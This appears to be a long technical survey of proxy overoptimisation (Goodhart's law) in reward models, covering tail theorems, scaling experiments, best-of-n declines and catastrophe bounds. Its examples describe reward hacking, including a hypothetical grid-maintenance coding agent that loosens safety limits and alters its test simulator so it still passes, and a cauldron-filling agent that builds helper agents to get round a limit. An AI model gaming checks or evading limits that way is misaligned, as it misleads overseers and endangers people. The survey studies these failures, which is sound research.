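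Zhang and colleagues made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They used the score from a stronger reward model in place of V, and with a KL penalty this score rose at first and then collapsed. Stretching the proxy's scores keeps every reply in the same rank order, so it would make no difference to best-of-n. It matters in reinforcement learning because the size of each reward affects how much the policy changes.

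Theorem 4 shows that more optimisation helps when V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the mean V under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy raises V exactly as if it were optimising V directly. It also raises X, but without lowering V.

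The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails. With exponential error, the average of e^(U/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists. Tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as normal tails, avoid this problem.

### When goal and error are related

Theorems 4 to 6, unlike Theorems 1 to 3, assume that the error is independent of the goal, though for Theorem 4 the paper states this assumption in its discussion rather than in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. Their reward measurements suggest that the error is light-tailed, which would rule out overoptimisation if the error were also independent of the goal, but experiments with trained reward models do show overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that replies with high error may have features that people dislike.

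More optimisation can stop raising V even when the error averages zero at every level of V and every tail is light. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A very high proxy value U almost always comes from this noisy middle range, so selecting for high U cannot raise V much above 1. The paper gives the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0. The limit is actually 1, because a higher V within the middle range still makes a high U more likely, but V stops improving under either value.

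Majka and El-Mhamdi studied two kinds of dependence. In one, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. At high thresholds,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance, this gives t/2, as in the threshold example. If V has the larger variance, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so the outcome is benign. A positive covariance lowers the fraction, because more of a high U is then error. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 when c is 0, 0.62 when c is 0.3 and 0.78 when c is −0.3.

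If the condition on the variances does not hold, V can fall without limit as the threshold rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. U and V are then negatively correlated from the start, so the problem would be visible in ordinary data.

In the other case, the goal V follows an exponential distribution, so it cannot go below zero, while the error X follows a power law and tends to be large when V is small. As the threshold rises, V falls to zero, which makes the outcome strong, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the average V is about 0.0001 if the error's tail is x⁻² and about 0.000001 if it is x⁻³. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse. The result depends on how the error varies with the goal, and the lighter-tailed error here was constructed so that a given large error implies a smaller V.

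El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which V is always negative and the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V. The error's tail, however, becomes slightly heavier as V becomes more negative. As the threshold t rises, the most negative options therefore come to produce most of the scores above it, and E[V | U ≥ t] falls to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of V would not reveal the problem.

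A proxy can also mislead without any extreme tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and finds that the effect of training depends on how the spurious part varies with the true one. In its example with only two points, training on human preferences lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs, although the reward looked predictive beforehand.

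### Error as a random variable

All these models treat error as a random variable, so they capture only part of extremal Goodhart. A joint distribution of V and X can describe an error that changes in unfamiliar conditions, but only if someone already knows how it changes.

In the circle example from the previous section, every tail was as light as possible, but a hard enough search still drove V towards zero. Theorem 6 does not apply there because V has an upper limit and depends on X. No measurement of the tails would have predicted the fall in V.

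El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more realistic version with a recommendation algorithm, which suggests content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy uses the same formula for user satisfaction as the goal and has no measurement noise. Its only error is that it underestimates how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy value, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539.

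### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the goal. It concludes that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. The theorems only partly support this conclusion. A heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal cancels the gains from optimisation but does not push V below its starting average. V falls below that average only if large errors coincide with low values of V, which may well be common but is a separate assumption from heavy tails.

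Researchers can measure the tail of U directly, but not the tail of X. If U is light-tailed, X probably is too, although a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat.

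The Pythia scores for random tokens and the Starling scores for Llama's text were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama text, because a working language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored only a few points above average and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise mean reward by less than 0.03. If the reward distribution had a heavy tail, a much larger gain would have been possible for the same divergence.

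This is reasonable evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but a sample of 16,000 provides almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger method might have found higher scores.

Estimates of tail shape can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted the standard statistical model for extreme values nor checked whether its estimates were stable. Zhou's tests used a classifier that scores text for toxicity. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to make the tail of the scores much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was about a thirtieth as large. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted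 them to an unbounded scale, where the tails were light.

More recent reward models give similar results under ordinary sampling. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to attempts at competition mathematics problems. In nine additional examples, the top 20 per cent of scores closely fitted a normal tail, although the rest of the distribution was irregular.

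Classifying each reward model as light-tailed or heavy-tailed may still be too simple. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 replies to each, and found a wide range from light to heavy. However, they use "heavy" to mean that many replies score close to a fixed maximum, so their results do not show that any of these prompts meets the conditions of Theorem 5.

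The tail can also change once a policy starts to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack the same Skywork model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, though this does not prove it was strictly heavy-tailed. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

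## What happens when trained AI systems are pushed against a proxy?

To find when V starts to fall in a real system, researchers have to measure it at many levels of optimisation pressure, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. V was the gold model's score, which takes little compute to calculate for any reply.

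### The 2022 experiments

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The prompts were written instructions for a wide range of language tasks. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of replies and marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair as better. The researchers trained proxies on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They rescaled the gold scores so that the base policy's average was 0 and the variance was 1.

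The researchers then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning. With both methods, V rose at first and then fell, while U kept rising.

They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence. Its formula for best-of-n follows from the ranks of the replies. Let u be a reply's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst reply the base policy could write to 1 for the best. For the base policy, every rank is equally likely. The best of n replies ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

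KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

The average of log u for the winning reply is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (6.908 − 0.999) and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000 (11.002 − 1.000). In general, for example when replies can tie, the formula is only an upper bound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits this result to Beirami and colleagues.

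Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: V = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: V = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, although the larger experiment extended the KL divergence only from about 6 nats to 10.

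The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β·d, is zero. That is at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and V is α²/(4β). Since KL is close to log n − 1 for large n, the best number of replies to draw is about

n = exp(1 + α²/(4β²)).

The following table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, which put the peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

| Replies drawn (n) | KL (nats) | V under the fitted formula |
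|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

V would return to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-n therefore wastes a lot of computing before it does much harm. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from 6.25 nats to 25.

Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula for the curve cannot be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

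Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of V against U, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised U at a given divergence but did not measurably raise V, so it had much the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

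Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher V and gained less than the smaller policy, but the divergence at which V peaked and the gap between U and V were almost the same.

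### Was the decline extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues argue that regressional Goodhart alone could not explain these curves. If V and the error were independent and normally distributed, V would keep rising with U. They attribute part of the early shortfall to regressional Goodhart and expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the later decline, which the β term describes. On this reading, optimisation moves the replies outside the range of the training data, where the proxy's scores track V less well.

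The steady fall in β supports this reading, because a larger reward model would probably generalise better to unfamiliar replies. The curves do not prove it, though, since V could also rise and then fall if the error were heavy-tailed or were larger when V is low. For best-of-n, "outside the range" can only mean rare under the base policy, because every reply is sampled from that policy.

If unfamiliar replies are the problem, new comparisons collected along the way should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this might help. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, then

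V = k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

The new proxies add β·d·log k to V. They reduce only the loss that β describes, so regressional Goodhart remains. The formula must fail for large enough k, because the fitted curve does not hold over very short distances.

### How much optimisation do the data support?

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for both data and optimisation pressure. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in V grows roughly as

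√min(log M, K).

They derive it from a simplified model. Each possible reply has its own V, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each reply is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses without any information about V, so its average is μ. The optimised policy can use the M comparisons. Its gain G, the amount by which its average V exceeds μ, satisfies

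G ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof finds one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality that holds for any quantity f, any optimised distribution P and any base distribution Q:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f].

Set f = t·(V − μ) for some positive t. Under the base policy, V behaves like an ordinary normal draw, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

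G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

For the data, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. The policy knows nothing about any other reply, whose expected V is still μ. So the gain cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest V − μ among the suitable replies in the dataset, or zero if none is positive. On average there are at most 2pM such replies. Since e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(V − μ)) over those replies,

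E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t·E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing the best t as before gives the second limit, σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed either limit, so the smaller one applies.

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that achieve this rate of growth, up to a constant factor. The law therefore suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). If p were 1, the data limit would become tighter than the KL limit at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data would raise the upper limit on the gain by only 37 per cent.

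The theorem limits how much optimisation can raise V, but it does not predict that V will fall. In the construction, U is the expected value of V given the comparisons, so the average U under any policy equals the average V. Optimising such a proxy too hard therefore stops raising V but does not lower it. For V to fall, the proxy must score replies wrongly where it has little data, as a trained reward model may. The simplified model also assumes that comparisons give no information about replies outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises to them from similar replies.

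To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest V that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 per cent for one based on M. The law also fitted well when the researchers reweighted replies by an exponential of their proxy score, and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

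This is strong evidence that the returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M. √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Since each training step used 600 comparisons, the proxies with more data also trained for longer. However, Gao and colleagues had found that training on the same data four times instead of once did not change V, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

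### Does V have to fall?

A proxy can be wrong without causing any decline. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals V plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the replies are still ranked correctly, so drawing more of them can only help.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for V as optimisation pressure rises.

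| Their name for the shape | V under weak optimisation | V under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

Their analysis uses the rank u from the derivation of the KL formula. Let v(u) be the average V of replies at rank u. The average V for best-of-n is then

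∫₀¹ v(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, this average depends more and more on v near u = 1. V eventually falls if v slopes downwards there, meaning that the very highest-scoring replies are worse than those just below them, and eventually rises if v slopes upwards. Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope near u = 0 to predict the effect of weak optimisation, but this is less reliable because V averages over every rank even when n = 1. For example, if v rises to a peak at the tenth percentile and then falls steadily, the slope near u = 0 is upwards, yet going from one draw to two lowers V.

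Khalaf and colleagues also state that V can turn at most once, whatever the goal, which is too broad. Suppose replies are correct if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and wrong otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct reply rises from 40 per cent at n = 1 to 61 per cent at n = 3, falls to 5 per cent at n = 45, and rises again to 63 per cent at n = 1,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker rule in *Whether or Where?* that allows such cases. The best-of-n curve can have no more turns than v, so a single peak in v produces at most one peak in the curve.

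Khalaf and colleagues tested small proxies against AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 replies to each and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the proxies' training labels. V sometimes rose and then fell as optimisation increased. When a proxy conflicted with AlpacaRM throughout, it was best not to optimise at all.

### Replacing the gold model with exact checks

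A weakness of all these experiments is that the "goal" is another model. If the gold model and the proxy have the same blind spots, a reply that exploits them looks like an improvement. The gold model may also misjudge replies that are unlike its training data. A fall in the gold model's score is therefore good evidence that the two models disagree, but weaker evidence that a person would like the reply less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

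Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this weakness, at least where V means correctness, because no model has to judge the result. Hsu and colleagues tested three language models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, using four reward models and up to 1,024 replies per question. Accuracy rose at first with every selection method, but with best-of-n it typically fell as n grew further, even though the proxy score kept rising.

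The same team proposes a selection method called Best-of-Tails, which adjusts its caution to each prompt. It scales the proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1 and then picks a reply at random, with weights proportional to

[1 + (s − 1) · U/λ]^(1/(s − 1)).

The constant λ controls how strongly the score U matters, and s varies between 1 and 2. Near s = 1, the weight is e^(U/λ), which strongly favours the top scores. At s = 2, it is 1 + U/λ, which rises much more slowly with the score. With λ = 0.1, a reply that scores 1 is 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 when s is near 1, but only 1.8 times as likely when s = 2.

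Best-of-Tails chooses s from the shape of the score distribution. When many replies score close to the maximum, it uses a larger s, which makes its selection more cautious. In the tests, it was more accurate than an always-cautious rule and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. But its estimate of the shape can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 replies.

### Can a decline be foreseen?

Best-of-Tails needs no labels because it uses only the proxy scores, but the shape of their distribution does not show whether the top-scoring replies are any good. Gui and colleagues use a sample of replies already marked right or wrong to measure what they call tail excess, which is the average V of the top-scoring replies minus the average V of all replies. If it is negative, the top-scoring replies are worse on average than replies chosen at random.

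The measure, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores, while the estimate in Best-of-Tails also depends on their spacing. Squaring each score's distance from the maximum would double the estimate without changing which replies best-of-n chooses.

Gui and colleagues focus on the top of the ranking because best-of-n mostly selects from there. About half of the replies that best-of-64 selects come from the top 1 per cent of ranks. A reward model can therefore do well on average accuracy, the usual test, and still fail. In one of their simulations, the reward model put 83 per cent of pairs in the right order, but V declined because the error was most variable when V was low.

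One test of tail excess used a public dataset with 32 replies per prompt, covering five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. It included thirteen reward models, and tail excess among the top four replies was negative in only six of the 65 combinations of task and model, all of them in programming. One of these six models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had dropped by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, the share fell from the first extra draw and had dropped by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32.

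To see whether they could have predicted such problems, the researchers split the prompts in half. They used one half to measure tail excess and choose a limit on n, and the other to check whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in nine of 130 checks. Tail excess separated those nine from the rest with a score of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, and the difference was well within the margin of error. A measure based only on the spread of the proxy scores did worse than chance, at 0.355.

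That last result is evidence against relying on scores alone, but it doesn't test Best-of-Tails, which uses a different estimate. Gui and colleagues could not run Best-of-Tails because the dataset lacked the information needed to scale the scores. The two methods also suit different situations, because tail excess requires marked replies and Best-of-Tails does not.

No sample can rule out a problem at a larger n. Suppose a reward model goes wrong only in the top 0.1 per cent of ranks. This flaw can change the share of correct replies by at most 3.2 percentage points at n = 32, but by up to 63 points at n = 1,000. This may partly explain why declines were rare in this dataset and common in the tests by Hsu and colleagues, who drew up to 1,024 replies. The reward models also differed.

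A smaller experiment by Gui and colleagues comes closer to testing how a reward model performs on unfamiliar input. They collected 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. Accuracy did not clearly decline up to n = 256 when the model was given the question and answer in the usual layout, but when it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points.

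The missing question alone does not explain this. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation layout led to a fall of only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. The unfamiliar layout probably contributed, though the experiment does not isolate its effect.

### Tests with live users

Exact checks work only for tasks with a definite right answer. For other goals, the most direct evidence comes from companies that test different models on real users.

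Sometimes the proxy keeps working under optimisation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then gave this prediction a small or a larger weight in training, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the small weight and 28 per cent with the larger one. Strong optimisation could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model was still right about what earns hearts, but a heart does not always mean that the user is satisfied.

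In another test, gains on the proxy did not carry over to users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports on two versions of a commercial recommendation system trained with reinforcement learning. One version improved some reward scores but did not significantly raise or lower the main measures of user engagement. The other, which limited reinforcement learning updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, did increase engagement. The two versions ran in separate experiments.

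Developers can also try to stay within the range where the proxy is reliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat model. The team treats each reward model as an accurate guide to what users find engaging only near the current version, so it keeps each update small and collects new data before the next one. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. Because the tests compared each new version with a baseline, rather than small updates with large ones, they do not show how much the small updates contributed.

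## How bad can the most extreme outcome of an objective be?

In the experiments described so far, over-optimising a proxy led to worse replies or less accurate answers. How much worse a more powerful system could make things depends partly on which extreme outcome we mean. Suppose an AI system is asked to make people smile and can choose between four plans, which we have given invented scores.

| Plan | Proxy U (smiles) | Goal V (well-being) |
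|---|---|---|
| Put on comedy shows | 60 | 60 |
| Give everyone a drug that causes smiling | 60 | −20 |
| Turn the planet into tiny smiling faces | 100 | −50 |
| Make everyone as miserable as possible | 0 | −100 |

The tiny faces maximise the proxy. Of the plans that score 60, the drug has the lowest V, so a plan with that score can be as bad as the drug. Making everyone miserable minimises the goal, but a system that maximised smiles would never choose to do that. The outcome that maximises the proxy also minimises the goal only in special cases, such as the "strong" outcome defined by Majka and El-Mhamdi.

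### Outcomes that maximise the proxy

In an early debate about AI safety, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. Yudkowsky (2016) named this problem in *Edge instantiation*. For most objectives that people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of what is possible, and it looks like a very odd example of what they wanted or not like an example at all.

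The cause is maximisation as well as the ambiguity of "smile". A system that chose at random among things that count as smiles might do something unexpected, but one that maximises their number will reliably go to an extreme. With a fixed amount of material, halving the size of each face doubles the number of faces, so the largest number requires the smallest possible faces. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

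A weaker system might be able to raise the number of smiles only by making people happy. Its designers would then see the objective working well until the system became capable enough to make tiny smiling faces instead.

Yudkowsky's other example shows why forbidding one bad solution often leads to another. Someone tells an AI agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. But the objective rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so the agent floods the workplace. The designer then forbids it from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within the limit by building other agents, which flood the workplace instead.

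The designer might next give a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer raises the score, but the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. It does this by building more agents that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or someone removes water.

A ban removes some plans but leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. If most plans near the top are bad, the next one probably is too. If each high-scoring plan independently had a 99 per cent chance of being bad, the designer would have to ban 99 plans on average before an acceptable one ranked first. Banning whole categories of plan would be faster, but designers can ban only the categories they think of, and a more capable agent can consider plans that the designers cannot.

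The argument has two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable system could pursue almost any objective. Greater capability would therefore not by itself make a system do what its designers meant. The second premise is that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write V down exactly, and maximising it would produce the outcome they wanted.

Yudkowsky hypothesises that edge instantiation will matter in practice and resist simple fixes, though he does not claim it is unsolvable. He gives no probability, but considers edge instantiation one reason to expect disaster by default if people build advanced agents with the attitudes common in 2016.

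### What a high proxy score guarantees

Outcomes with the same proxy score can differ greatly in what the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this makes optimisation harmful.

Suppose two goods, in amounts a and b, draw on the same 10 units of resources, so a + b cannot exceed 10. People value both goods according to V = ln a + ln b. The proxy counts only the first, so U = a. At the start, a is 2 and b is 8.

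| Proxy U = a | Most b available | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

V rises until the goods are equal, returns to its starting value at (8, 2), and then falls without limit as b approaches zero. These figures assume that the agent wastes nothing. If it can waste resources, V has no lower limit at any proxy score, because the proxy does not penalise destroying almost all of b.

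In the general model, people value L attributes of the world, and V rises continuously with each one. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy U rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The agent changes the world step by step until U approaches its highest possible value.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise U. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

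Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss is as large as anyone cares to name. For any level v, however low, optimising any such proxy eventually brings V down to v or below if both of these hold:

- The set of possible states with V of at least v is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than v.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

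If U fluctuates on its way up, V may recover at times, but it keeps returning to v or below.

To prove this, consider only the states where V is at least v. This set is compact, so some state in it has the highest U. From that state, the agent can still raise U by giving up some of an omitted attribute to gain more of one in the proxy. The new state has a higher U than any state in the set, so its V must be below v. The argument does not depend on waste or on how the agent searches, so even the best outcome with a high enough proxy score is bad.

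The two-goods example fits the theorem if we treat ln a and ln b as the attributes, because neither has a lower limit. The second condition makes a large difference. If b could not fall below 3, maximising a would end at (7, 3), where V is 3.04, still better than at the start. If the minimum were 1, it would end at (9, 1), where V is 2.20. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has the same structure, but neither attribute can fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

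Compactness matters too. Suppose a and b are balances in two bank accounts with unlimited overdrafts, and people care only about the total. An agent that moves money from b to a can raise the proxy indefinitely without making anyone poorer. Theorem 2 includes the converse that if the set is not compact for some v, an agent can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while V keeps returning to v or above. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that an incomplete objective is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

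Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 2 and the others at about 6.8, so V is 17.6. As the system optimises the proxy, V rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

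The paper treats this example as an application of Theorem 2, but that theorem requires every reduction in an attribute to free some resources. With a sum of squares, reducing an attribute below zero uses resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore shows a real but limited loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use the model to suggest a remedy based on sensitivity, their term for the extra V that people get from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute. At (2, 8), the sensitivity of a is 1/2 and that of b is 1/8, so a proxy that counts only a is a good choice there. At (5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and optimising a any further lowers V. They prove that people can gain at every stage by putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and changing it before the agent has moved too far.

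Regularly updating the proxy works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent can waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Another remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in U is also a gain in V. Doing this while regularly updating the proxy leads to the best possible state, but the agent would have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

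### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

Designers could avoid the resource problem by giving the proxy some information about everything they value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information that would take.

In their model, an outcome is a complete course of events. Each outcome o has a goal value V(o) between −1 and 1, and a proxy value U(o). The designer fixes U before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each of its policies is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected U. The researchers call the objective consequentialist because it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

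One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy combines the number of outages with the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Both changes raise the score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

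The definition of catastrophe uses two reference values:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average V that a policy can achieve if someone chooses it without any information about the environment or the goal.
- The primordial value, m, is the best average V that results when a capable agent maximises an objective chosen without any such information.

Marklund and colleagues expect V₀ to be much higher than m. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective, and hardly any such rearrangement would be good for people. Performance is catastrophic if the average V is below a threshold T, which lies between m + σ/2 and V₀. Here σ is the standard deviation of V when the agent maximises the best uninformed objective.

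Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that U must contain about V for the agent to reach T. With q = m + σ/2 and logarithms to base 2, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) · [ T log(T/q) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − q)) ].

An outcome's attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

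A simplified version shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one conceivable outcome in 1,000 is safe, with V = 1, and all the others have V = 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest U in that group, so an average V of 0.5 requires a safe outcome at the top of half the groups. This takes about 4 bits of information per group. Information about one group does not help with any other, so the total is about 4 million bits.

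Suppose that nine policies in ten lead to a safe outcome. Randomly chosen policies then have an average V of 0.9, although only one conceivable outcome in 1,000 is safe. An agent that optimises a proxy containing a million bits of information about V can achieve an average V of at most 0.17.

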